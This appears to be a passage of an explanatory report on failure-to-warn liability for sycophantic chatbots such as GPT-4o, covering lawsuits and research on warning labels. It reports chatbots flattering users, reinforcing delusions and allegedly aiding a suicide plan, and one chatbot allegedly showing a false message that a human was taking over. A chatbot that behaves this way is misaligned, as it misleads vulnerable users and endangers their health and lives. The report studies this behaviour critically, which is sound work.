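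Federal judge Richard Seeborg touched on this question in April 2026 in *Lyons v. OpenAI*. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, claims that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. OpenAI wanted the case to wait for a separate state lawsuit over the mother's death. Seeborg refused, partly because failure to warn depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). On that view, showing that OpenAI knew GPT-4o was flattering would not by itself prove it knew the model could reinforce a delusion, let alone that a deluded user might become violent.

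Because nobody intended the behavior, a plaintiff could argue that it was a manufacturing defect, but courts would probably reject this. A product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design", however careful the maker was, and the plaintiff doesn't have to show that the maker could have known. OpenAI's published guidelines had included an instruction not to be sycophantic since February 2025, so the flattering GPT-4o arguably departed from its intended design. But the category is meant for single units that come out wrong, such as a cracked bottle, and every user had the same model. The guidelines are more useful to plaintiffs as evidence that OpenAI knew of the problem.

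### A product that its maker keeps running

For a long time, the duty to warn generally ended when the seller handed over the product. Section 10 of the Restatement extends it past the sale if a reasonable seller would give a warning. That depends on whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, whether it can identify the people who need the warning and they are probably unaware of the danger, whether it can reach them with a warning they can act on, and whether the risk is serious enough to justify the effort.

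A company that sold a power saw 15 years ago may not know who owns it now, but OpenAI has accounts for many of its users and can show a message to anyone who opens ChatGPT. The Restatement also describes constant monitoring of products in use as too burdensome for most sellers, though courts have long expected it of drug makers. OpenAI already collects ratings and runs A/B tests on live conversations. If it can use this information to make ChatGPT more popular, it can probably also use it to look for harm without too much burden.

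A chatbot also complicates the idea of a sale. The company produces each reply on its own computers with whatever model it is running that day, so the man with the food truck may be using a different product in May than he was in March. A court could reasonably treat every conversation, or at least every update, as a new supply. The original duty to warn would then depend on what the company knew on the day of the conversation, and it would cover most of what section 10 would add.

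Section 10 still matters for people who have already received bad advice. When OpenAI withdrew the April update, users still had the advice it had given them during the few days it ran. OpenAI's public accounts of the problem could help those who read them. A targeted notice in the affected conversations would have reached many more people, and could have suggested that they review any decision they had discussed.

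The Restatement limits the duty to recall more than the duty to warn. Section 11 holds a company liable for failing to recall a product only if a government ordered the recall under a law, or if the company started one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. So OpenAI might have had a duty to tell users about the April update, but the Restatement would not have required it to withdraw the update.

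### GPT-4o at three dates

OpenAI could hardly have called sycophancy unknowable before the update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had already reported it in all five AI assistants tested, including two OpenAI models. OpenAI acknowledged on May 2, 2025, that it had been discussing the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. It is less clear whether OpenAI could have known that this version would be much worse. A plaintiff would point to the testers who felt that something was off and to the reported chat channel about the problem, while OpenAI would point to its favorable test results.

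The more serious harms were less well established. In October 2024, Garcia's suit publicly linked a chatbot to a suicide, and in March 2025 OpenAI published its own research with MIT on emotional dependence. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis, but this was a hypothesis without documented cases. An expert in the field would have known of it. Courts could differ on whether the hypothesis made the risk knowable or only imaginable, and on whether reasonable testing would have confirmed the risk.

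This early period matters for the best-known suit against OpenAI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the update. His parents can't rely on anything OpenAI learned from releasing or withdrawing the update, so they must show what the company knew, or could have known, about earlier versions.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI could no longer deny knowing about the risk in general. On May 2 it wrote that the update had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, and it listed mental health and emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns. OpenAI could argue that this described a version it had withdrawn, but its chief executive had also criticized the version it restored. Soelberg died on August 5, 2025, after this disclosure, so his estate has a stronger argument about knowledge than the Raines do. Knowledge can also increase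 the damages a company owes. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides for a legal education program, notes that juries have awarded punitive damages against companies that knew of a danger and failed to warn.

As of December 2026, no large developer could plausibly claim not to know about sycophancy. The dispute has moved to more specific behavior. According to The San Francisco Focal, the lawsuit over the April 2026 death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and raised existential ideas unprompted. If so, the chatbot did more than agree with him, and evidence that OpenAI knew about sycophancy would address only part of the claim.

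News coverage and research about a risk make it easier for plaintiffs to prove that the company knew of it, but they also make it easier for the company to argue that users knew.

### What users know and what a warning would have to add

A maker doesn't have to warn about dangers that are obvious or generally known, such as the sharpness of a knife. Many people have now heard that chatbots flatter their users. A defendant could cite the forum users who joke about it, or the students in Bo and colleagues' experiment who could describe sycophantic chatbots from their own experience.

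But people can know about a danger in general without understanding the one that injures them. In *Hon v. Stroh Brewery* (1987), a man died of pancreatitis at 26 after drinking two or three cans of beer on about four nights a week. Everyone knows that heavy drinking is dangerous, but a federal appeals court held that a jury could find that the public did not know this amount could kill. Similarly, people may know that a chatbot overpraises their poems without suspecting that it will confirm a delusion. Most of the students Bo and colleagues studied also failed to notice sycophancy in practice. A plaintiff with a serious injury should often be able to satisfy this element today. It will be harder to satisfy in a case about everyday flattery, especially as the public learns more.

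If the danger is not obvious, the next question is whether the existing notices are good enough. ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes doesn't disclose that the mistakes will tend to favor the user, but section 2(c) doesn't describe what a better warning has to contain. The legal scholars Henderson and Twerski propose requiring plaintiffs to specify a "reasonable alternative warning", much as they have to specify a reasonable alternative design, according to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell. This would be useful in sycophancy cases because a plaintiff would have to choose between, say, "ChatGPT may agree with you when you are wrong" on every screen and an alert to parents, and then explain how the chosen warning would have prevented the injury.

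Without such a requirement, almost any missing warning can look careless afterwards. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* explains that adding a sentence costs so little that leaving it out may seem negligent, even if it would have prevented only a few injuries. It also notes that too many warnings can confuse or desensitize people. A chatbot can flatter, invent facts, encourage dependence and mishandle a crisis, and a company that listed every such risk could end up with a notice that nobody reads.

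A safety message can also be inadequate because it is false. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a young man who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing the conversation to a human when no human took over, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). If so, the message may have been worse than none, since someone who believes help is coming has less reason to look for it elsewhere.

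### Would the user have heeded it?

The last element is causation. Even if OpenAI should have warned users, a plaintiff has to show that a warning would have changed the outcome. This is often impossible to prove directly, because it depends on what someone would have done if warned, and in many of the chatbot cases that person is dead.

Many courts apply a heeding presumption, assuming that people would have followed an adequate warning unless the defendant shows otherwise. New Jersey adopted one for asbestos in *Coffman v. Keene* (1993). Geistfeld found in *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation* that most courts presumed causation, and he criticized the draft Restatement for requiring plaintiffs to prove it. He argued that without the presumption, sellers would have too little incentive to warn about risks they can't remove. The counterargument is that if people usually ignore a kind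 of warning, the presumption makes companies pay for injuries that no warning would have prevented.

California law is less favorable to plaintiffs. In *Huitt v. Southern California Gas* (2010), a state appeals court declined to presume that people would have heeded a warning, so plaintiffs in the San Francisco cases will probably need to produce evidence that one would have made a difference. Habib's father told a reporter that his son "wouldn't have touched" ChatGPT if he had known of a risk. A court might allow similar testimony, but a jury would have to consider that a grieving parent is speaking in hindsight.

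In states that presume a user would have heeded a warning, a defendant can try to rebut the presumption with evidence that the user already knew of the danger, never read warnings or had ignored similar ones. Chatbot companies have unusually good access to such evidence because they keep the conversations. Most manufacturers have to ask witnesses whether a customer read the label, but OpenAI may be able to show which messages appeared on the screen and what the user typed next.

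OpenAI made an argument of this kind in November 2025, in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI could argue that if he disregarded those messages, he would have disregarded another.

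The argument has a weakness, because advice to call a helpline is not a warning about the chatbot. A user who reads it doesn't learn that the chatbot may also be too ready to agree with him, and his parents don't see it. If the same chatbot urged him to get help and also, as his parents allege, helped him plan his death, his failure to follow the advice is poor evidence of how he or his family would have responded to a warning that ChatGPT was unsafe for him.

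Evidence about other people is also relevant. A defendant could cite Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that many people prefer a sycophantic chatbot, though experiments that put labels on such chatbots would be more direct evidence. But an average can't establish what one person would have done if warned. A warning that changes the behavior of one user in twenty is a weak safety measure, though the plaintiff may be one of the users it would have influenced.

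The heeding presumption also leaves a gap in sycophancy cases. It assumes the user would have followed the warning, and following a drug label usually means doing something definite, such as not taking the drug with alcohol. If the man with the food truck reads that his chatbot may be too agreeable and believes it, he still has to work out which parts of its reply to discard. He might ignore the compliments but keep the budget that leaves out insurance. A court could presume that he took the warning seriously and still find that it would not have prevented the harm.

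The clearest claims are those in which heeding the warning means not using the chatbot. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off Character.AI if she had known its dangers. The defendants objected that she had not described any habit of monitoring his technology, using parental controls or reading software warnings. Judge Conway agreed that failing to read a warning, or already knowing the risk, would break the causal chain under Florida law. But she knew of no authority requiring a plaintiff to plead "a history of heeding warnings", and she let the claim continue. Plaintiffs in other cases involving minors have also argued that companies should have warned parents, according to *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a defense-side article on Mondaq.

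A warning aimed at users has even less chance of protecting other people. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman who says her former boyfriend stalked her alleges that ChatGPT fueled his delusions about her. Her claims include failure to warn. A notice on his screen would have helped only if he had heeded it, and by her account he was delusional. To protect herself, she would have needed a warning of her own, which OpenAI could have sent only if it had known about the particular threat. In a separate suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Plaintiffs who were not users may have to prove that the company knew what a particular user intended, not just that it knew its product was risky.

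### What judges have decided so far

Garcia's failure-to-warn claim survived a motion to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Judge Conway therefore did not decide whether Character.AI was dangerous, whether the company had failed to warn, or whether a warning would have saved Sewell. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury will decide those questions. The law professor Eric Goldman writes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins of this kind may give plaintiffs "false hope", though he also sees a possibility that such suits could overwhelm the AI industry.

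Conway's reasoning about negligence may help later plaintiffs. She held that, if Garcia's allegations were true, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. Many of the allegations concerned what Google knew before Character.AI existed. Garcia said that Google employees had raised concerns that people would "ascribe too much meaning" to the text of an earlier chatbot, built by the engineers who later founded Character Technologies. Internal warnings like these are the most direct evidence that a company knew of a risk.

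Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their amended complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, includes claims of failure to warn and design defect, each pleaded under both strict liability and negligence. *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, a complaint from June 2026, includes the same four claims. Pleading each theory both ways keeps the negligence claims alive if a court decides that ChatGPT is not a product.

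In February 2026, a judge combined the Raines' case with 11 others for joint management. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines objected. The order, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also paused challenges to the complaints until a new judge took over. The lawyers who requested coordination alleged that OpenAI failed to warn consumers and designed ChatGPT with "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". The judge decided only that the cases were complex and similar enough to handle together.

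The other 2026 rulings are also limited. Seeborg's decision in *Lyons* lets the federal case go ahead but does not settle what OpenAI knew. In the stalking case, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order protected the woman, at least for a few weeks, by restricting the product. It did not address whether OpenAI should have warned anyone.

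By December 1, 2026, the San Francisco group had grown to 33 suits, now before Judge Ethan Schulman. Lawyers had told the court earlier in the year to expect at least 50, according to the legal news service MLex. The people in these cases used ChatGPT at different times, so even a finding about what OpenAI knew on one date would not decide every case.

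## When do warnings work for other products?

Courts that presume people heed warnings do so as a matter of policy. Studies of warnings for cigarettes, alcohol, medicines, gambling and false news have found that people heed them anywhere from fairly often to almost never.

For a warning to work, the user has to notice it, understand it, believe it, feel that it applies to them and then act on it. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar sequence for smokers, from attention through reactions and beliefs to intentions and behavior.

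The losses at each step multiply. Suppose, to invent some figures, that 80 percent of a chatbot's users notice a warning, 80 percent of those understand it, 70 percent of those believe it, 50 percent of those think it applies to them, and 40 percent of those do something about it. The share who act is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \approx 0.09$$

or about 9 users in 100. If the company made the warning impossible to miss, the figure would rise only to 11. If the warning told people exactly what to do, and 80 percent instead of 40 percent of those who reached the last step did it, the figure would double to 18.

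The man with the food truck would probably drop out at the fourth step, because he could accept that chatbots flatter people and still think his own budget deserved the praise.

### Effects at each step

*Meta-Analyses of the Effectiveness of Warning Labels* (Argo and Main, 2004) combined experiments on consumer warnings and found that compliance depended on how much money, time or effort it took. *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (Purmehdi and colleagues, 2017) gathered 243 results from 66 articles, more than three times as many as any earlier meta-analysis. It separated labels that ask people to cut down or quit from labels about using a product safely. Its figures are correlations, where 0 means the label made no difference and 1 would be a perfect relationship.

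| Outcome | Labels about cutting down or quitting | Labels about safe use |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Comprehension | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Recall | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Judgment | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Behavior | 0.18 | 0.39 |

The two behavior figures are roughly 0.37 and 0.85 standard deviations. Although labels about safe use didn't change people's judgments any more than the other labels did, they had a larger effect on behavior, likely because they require less of people. Someone can put on gloves and keep using the bleach, but a smoker who heeds the label has to give up something they enjoy. The rows come from different sets of studies, so they don't follow one group of people from step to step.

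A warning about sycophancy doesn't clearly belong in either column. Like a safe-use label, it lets people keep using the product, but there is no obvious precaution for chatbot users that is equivalent to wearing gloves.

E-cigarette warnings that name specific health risks generally discourage vaping more than warnings about addiction do, according to a review described in HealthDay's *Vape Package Warnings Can Deter Use, But Current Rules Are Lacking* (2025). By that standard, "this chatbot may be overly agreeable" is a weak warning. "This chatbot may not mention what is missing from your business plan" would be better, but a company would need a great many warnings that specific.

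### Cigarettes and alcohol

Noar and colleagues combined 37 experiments, with 33,613 participants, that compared picture warnings on cigarettes with text-only warnings. Picture warnings attracted more attention (*d* = 0.79) and strengthened intentions to quit (*d* = 0.54), but did not make people think that harm was more likely (*d* = 0.02). Only one experiment measured smoking itself, and all but one questioned people only immediately after they saw the warnings.

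The experiments are also a reason to be careful about asking people which warning they find effective. Participants who saw both kinds rated the pictures as much more motivating than the words (*d* = 1.37). When each person saw only one kind, the gap was less than half as large (*d* = 0.51). A chatbot company that showed users several notices side by side could easily overestimate how well the best one would work on its own.

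In *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016) tested whether picture warnings change what smokers do. For four weeks they put labels on the cigarette packs of 2,149 smokers in California and North Carolina. Half received one of the text warnings that the law already required on the side of the pack, and half received a picture and text covering the top half of the front and back. In the picture group, 40 percent tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34 percent in the text group. At the end, 5.7 percent of the picture group had not smoked for a week, compared with 3.8 percent of the text group. The smokers reported these results themselves. Because both groups had some warning, the trial measures only what pictures add. Still, a gain of 6 percentage points in quit attempts is valuable when a label costs so little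 and reaches every smoker.

The pictures did this without changing how likely smokers thought they were to be harmed. Smokers who had the pictures felt more fear and disgust, thought more about the harms and talked about the warnings more. Apparently a warning can work by reminding people of a danger they already accept, so the steps don't have to happen in order. This is mildly encouraging for chatbots, since many users have already heard that chatbots flatter people. But users who feel uneasy about a chatbot may not have a response as simple as putting down a cigarette.

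A graphic warning may make smokers who don't want to quit uneasy without getting them to smoke less. Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions*, recruited 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit. For three months, participants bought cigarettes from the researchers in packs with graphic warnings, blank packs or ordinary American packs. Those with graphic packs came to enjoy their cigarettes less and thought more about quitting, but they cut down by about as much as the group with ordinary packs (2.2 cigarettes a day versus 2.0). Saliva tests from about two-thirds of the participants also found no difference. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect, and roughly 40 percent of the people who received special packs got at least half of their cigarettes elsewhere.

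Alcohol labels have a weaker record. Wilkinson's *Warnings on alcohol containers and advertisements* reports that the soundest evaluations come from the United States. The label there made people more aware of its message, but there is little evidence that it changed their drinking. However, pregnant women who drank lightly were drinking slightly less six months after the label appeared. They had a strong reason to avoid the harm and an obvious way to do it.

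Warnings also lose their effect over time. Noar and colleagues estimate that a pack-a-day smoker may see the pack 7,300 times a year. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products* summarizes research finding that the impact of cigarette warnings declined over time in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and that alternating between two sets didn't seem to help. Larger warnings may stay effective for longer.

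Warnings don't always lose all of their effect over time. *The Response of Smokers to Health Warnings on Packs* reports that 9.4 percent of British smokers had skipped a cigarette because of the warnings before large new ones were introduced. The figure was 11.7 percent soon afterwards and 10.9 percent about two years later. By then, smokers noticed and thought about the warnings less than they had soon after the change, but still more than before it. Britain removed branding from packs at the same time as it introduced the new warnings, which may explain part of the improvement.

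Some people avoid looking at warnings. In interviews for *Association Between Cigarette and Bidi Purchase Behavior (Loose vs Pack)*, smokers in India described getting used to the warning pictures on packs or trying not to look at them. One would flip the pack over, find another picture on the back, and put the pack in a bag. A line of gray text under a chat window is much easier to ignore than these pictures.

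### Labels on false news

Martel and Rand had considerable success with warning labels on news headlines that fact-checkers had found to be false. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) describes 21 experiments in which they asked 14,133 Americans either how accurate headlines were or how likely they were to share them. Some participants saw warnings on most of the false headlines, while others saw none. The warnings reduced belief in the labeled headlines by 27.6 percent and willingness to share them by 24.6 percent.

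Warnings also worked on people who distrusted fact-checkers, though less strongly, reducing their belief in the labeled content by 12.9 percent and their willingness to share it by 16.7 percent. So a warning can influence people who don't much trust its author, which might be useful to a chatbot company that has to warn about its own product. However, Martel and Rand measured survey answers, and they caution in their review *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (2023) that the benefit depends on how a platform implements its labels and what they are attached to.

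These labels are targeted notices, so a fact-checker has already recognized the problem and the reader doesn't have to. General warnings about false news have worked less well. In an experiment comparing the two, a general warning lowered belief in true headlines as well. A general warning about sycophancy could similarly lead people to dismiss praise they had earned or agreement when they were right.

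Targeted labels can cause a side effect called the implied truth effect. When some false stories are labeled, readers may assume that fact-checkers have approved the rest, even though nobody has checked them. Experiments have produced conflicting results about how often this happens, and labeling true stories as verified seems to prevent it. Similarly, if a chatbot flagged some of its replies as too agreeable, users might assume the rest were frank.

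Chatbot replies also take more work to check. A fact-checker can examine a headline once and label it for everyone who sees it. The reply about the food truck went to one man, and its worst fault was that it left insurance out of the budget. To warn him, a company would need a program that could examine each conversation and notice such omissions. A company with that program could use it to improve the reply instead.

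### Antidepressants and the cost of too much caution

A warning can also frighten people away from something that helps them. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began warning that antidepressants might be associated with suicidal thoughts and behavior in young people. It then added a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, and extended it to young adults in 2007. The agency wanted doctors to monitor these patients more closely.

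*Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) found 34 studies of what happened after the warnings and relied on the 11 with the strongest designs. Only one measured monitoring for suicidal thoughts, and it found no evidence that monitoring increased. Several found that patients received less care. Doctor visits for depression fell by 20 to 40 percent and antidepressant use by 20 to 50 percent, according to The Hospitalist, and drug poisonings and suicides then rose. Soumerai and colleagues want the FDA to replace the boxed warning with a routine one.

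Their conclusion is open to dispute because the FDA did not assign the warning at random, so something else that changed in those years could have contributed to the deaths. Soumerai and colleagues also use poisonings with psychiatric drugs as a proxy for suicide attempts, but some poisonings are accidents. According to HMP Global Learning Network, they urge caution about the monitoring result because it rests on a single study.

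Experts still disagree about how strongly to warn. *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (Dawson and Pies, 2026) concludes that antidepressants seem to protect adults overall and do not increase completed suicides among younger people, though it accepts that there are legitimate concerns about prescribing them to children. Britain is adding warnings, and in October 2026 its medicines regulator announced new and updated safety information for patients (MHRA, 2026). *Pharmacies could stock antidepressant suicidal behaviour warnings* (Marshall, 2026) reports that pharmacies could also stock a card about suicidal behavior before medicine packs include one.

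An alarming chatbot warning could do similar harm. The ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment still improved people's accuracy, so a warning that scared people away would deprive them of that help. This isn't inevitable. Noar said in a news release quoted by HealthDay that vaping warnings do not lead people to believe falsely that e-cigarettes are more harmful than cigarettes. But a sycophancy warning would have to discourage people from relying on some replies without discouraging them from using the others, and users would have to tell the two apart.

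### Reminders to stop

Reminders to take a break from a chatbot resemble messages used in gambling and social media. *Is "Pop-up" Messaging in Online Slot Machine Gambling Effective as a Responsible Gambling Strategy?* (Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths, 2014) examined a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games on an online slot machine. It compared 400,000 sessions from before the operator introduced the message with 400,000 from afterwards. Nine times as many players stopped at that point after the message was introduced, but they were still fewer than 1 in 100 of those who saw it.

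Auer and Griffiths (2015) then tested a fuller message telling players that few people play for that long and that their chances of winning had not improved. The new message doubled the share of players who stopped, from 0.67 to 1.39 percent.

TikTok had a similar result when it introduced a prompt for teenagers who had used the app for 60 minutes in a day. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, according to internal documents from a Kentucky lawsuit that NPR reported on in October 2024.

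Anyone can easily follow these reminders, but they work poorly because they interrupt people who want to continue. The small percentage who do stop can still be a lot of people on a popular service, and may include some who badly needed to. However, a break doesn't change the content of a conversation, so the man with the food truck could go for a walk and come back to the same compliments.

### Biased advisers and obvious flattery

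The closest precedents for sycophancy come from experiments on human advisers, since cigarettes and slot machines don't give advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a better view sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

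The advisers who gained from high estimates exaggerated more when they had to disclose this. They may have felt that exaggerating was acceptable once the listener had been warned, or they may have expected listeners to discount their advice and tried to compensate. Participants who received the disclosure made some allowance for the bias, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and their estimates were worse on average than those of participants who received no disclosure. The same researchers found this pattern again in further experiments, published in 2011.

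The advisers' reaction may not carry over to chatbots. A language model doesn't flatter people more because a warning is on the screen, although the company might feel less pressure to fix the problem. The listeners' difficulty does carry over, because knowing that an adviser is biased doesn't tell anyone how large the bias is. Participants in the coin experiment at least knew that the suggestions were probably too high, whereas a sycophantic chatbot leans toward whatever each user already thinks, which is sometimes right.

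Disclosure has worked better when advisers could avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept one. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to turn it down, and their advice was less biased as a result, so listeners benefited without having to discount it. By analogy, requiring companies to publish the results of sycophancy tests might help even users who never read them, if companies reduced sycophancy to avoid having bad results to publish.

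People can also resist influence better if they know it is coming. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined experiments on forewarnings of persuasion and found that warned people were generally less persuaded by the message that followed. This is the best argument from older research for warning chatbot users. But a person who expects a speech or a sales pitch can prepare counterarguments, while someone who asks a chatbot to look over a budget expects help and is unlikely to prepare arguments against their own plan.

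Recognizing flattery doesn't necessarily stop it from working, either. In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (Chan and Sengupta, 2010), participants imagined receiving a clothing store leaflet that praised their sense of style. The leaflet was obviously a mass mailing meant to sell clothes, and participants corrected for this when they had time to think. Their reactions to the store under time pressure remained more favorable and predicted their intentions a few days later better than their considered opinions did.

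An imagined store is very different from a chatbot that someone has confided in for months, and liking a store is different from believing its claims. Still, the result suggests that users who dismiss a compliment may be more affected by it than they think. A notice can prompt them to correct their considered judgment, but it has less effect on the good impression the compliment leaves.

### Which conditions sycophancy meets

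Warnings have generally worked best when people had a specific action to take, could recognize the hazard, wanted to avoid it, and did not see the same warning too often. Sycophancy meets some of these conditions better than others.

The worst problem is that users often miss sycophancy, and a general warning would still leave them to spot it. A company could instead label specific sycophantic responses, as fact-checkers label false claims, but only if it could detect sycophancy reliably.

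A warning could suggest a specific action, such as rewording the question or asking another chatbot. Both take more effort than putting on gloves, and users have to decide which conversations are worth checking. Argo and Main's finding about effort suggests that many people would not bother.

Whether users want to avoid sycophancy depends on why they're using the chatbot. Someone checking a tax bill presumably wants the right answer, but someone who has just quarreled with a sister may want comfort and prefer a sycophantic chatbot, as many of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants did. A warning would then face the same obstacle as a graphic cigarette label seen by a smoker who isn't ready to quit.

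Companies can control repetition more easily than the other conditions. A company could replace the permanent line of text with a notice that appears only when someone asks for advice about money, health or a relationship. But people who use a chatbot mainly for such advice would still see the notice constantly, and they have the most reason to keep reading it.

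## What happened when warnings were put on sycophantic chatbots?

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a sycophancy warning helps by putting one on a sycophantic chatbot in a study of 2,610 people. Several of the researchers had worked on the *Science* study of personal conflicts, and they reused much of its design.

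Participants first confirmed that they had been through something very similar to one of four ambiguous disputes, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. They then discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o with hidden instructions to treat whatever the user had done as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". The instructions also told it not to suggest any step, such as apologizing, unless the user asked. Everyone talked to this same chatbot, but the researchers randomly varied the banner above the chat:

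- One group saw no banner.
- One group saw an AI disclosure: "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- One group saw a short sycophancy warning, that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- One group saw a longer warning, which added that such behavior has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot. They also said how far they thought they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologize, repair the situation or change something about themselves. The experiment thus measured both perception (what people thought of the chatbot) and influence (how far it changed their judgments and intentions).

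The AI disclosure had no detectable effect on any of these ratings. Both sycophancy warnings made people see the chatbot as slightly less objective and less competent (*d* = −0.11 for each). Moral trust, which concerns qualities such as honesty, fell by 0.18 with the short warning and 0.16 with the longer one. People were also less inclined to use the chatbot again (−0.15 and −0.11), and the longer warning lowered their rating of its replies (−0.14). These effects are small. At the largest, *d* = −0.18, a random person who saw the warning would trust the chatbot less than a random person who saw no banner about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the warning made no difference.

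The warnings had even less effect on what people concluded about their own conflicts. People who saw the short warning felt less in the right by *d* = 0.08, and those who saw the longer one by 0.09. Willingness to make amends rose by 0.06 with the short warning and fell by 0.01 with the longer one. None of the differences is statistically significant.

### How much of a benefit the experiment rules out

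Because failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none, Ibrahim and colleagues set a rule before collecting the data. They would conclude that a banner had failed only if the 95 percent confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) excluded an improvement of *d* = 0.15, the smallest they considered worth caring about. Readers can apply the rule themselves using the published intervals.

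| Banner | Outcome | Estimated improvement (*d*) | Largest improvement in the interval | Rules out 0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | Feeling less in the right | 0.05 | 0.15 | No |
| Short warning | Feeling less in the right | 0.08 | 0.19 | No |
| Longer warning | Feeling less in the right | 0.09 | 0.20 | No |
| AI disclosure | Willingness to make amends | 0.03 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Short warning | Willingness to make amends | 0.06 | 0.17 | No |
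| Longer warning | Willingness to make amends | −0.01 | 0.09 | Yes |

Only two of the six comparisons pass, and only one of those involves a sycophancy warning. The AI disclosure's effect on how much people felt they were in the right is borderline, because the published figure is rounded to exactly the limit. The other results are inconclusive. The paper's abstract accurately reports that the warnings did "not reliably reduce" sycophancy's influence. Its title says the warnings did not shift that influence, but the data don't show this.

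An improvement of 0.15 is close to the gain in quit attempts from picture warnings in the four-week cigarette trial, which converts to a *d* of about 0.14. A banner costs almost nothing to add, so even an effect this small could be worth having.

The short warning's results are also weak evidence that warnings change people's perception of a chatbot more than its influence on them. The warning changed perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's feeling of being in the right by 0.08. Only the first change was statistically significant, but chance could easily account for the difference between the two. Willingness to make amends is better evidence of a gap, because the longer warning did not improve it at all.

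Even in the best case that the intervals allow, much of the influence remains. If we assume that the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, the best case of 0.20 standard deviations would be an improvement of 0.3 points. The gap between endorsement and criticism was 1.04 points in the live chats that Cheng and colleagues ran for the *Science* study. For willingness to make amends, the best case would be an improvement of about a quarter of a point, roughly half of the 0.49-point loss in those chats.

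This comparison takes its baseline from another study because Ibrahim and colleagues did not include a neutral or critical chatbot. This is the experiment's most serious limitation, because without such a group we can't tell how much the sycophantic chatbot influenced participants. If much of the effect in the *Science* study came from criticism making people contrite, these participants may have felt about as justified after the chat as before it, and the warning would have had little influence to remove.

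The results may not apply to ordinary chatbots. The experimental chatbot took the user's side whatever the user had done, so people who read the banner had many chances to see that it was accurate. A commercial chatbot agrees less consistently, which could make a warning harder to apply, and it also gives useful information. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot improved people's accuracy and made them more confident in their final choices, so a warning could deprive users of some of that benefit as well as protect them.

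A single conversation also can't show whether people learn to use a warning over time or stop noticing it. A warning could help by making people use the chatbot less, but the experiment didn't follow this up. Warned participants said they were a little less inclined to come back. If they did use the chatbot less, they would hear less flattery, even if the warning did nothing for them during use. But they were stating an intention about a chatbot they had known for eight turns. A warning may be less likely to deter someone who has confided in a chatbot for months.

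### Other warnings and lessons about AI

In *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, Marvel and Ju (2026) studied warnings in political discussions with a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues report that the warnings did not reduce the chatbot's tendency to make people overconfident about what they knew. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts shift political attitudes more than validation does, since a user who has learned to distrust compliments will still have read those facts.

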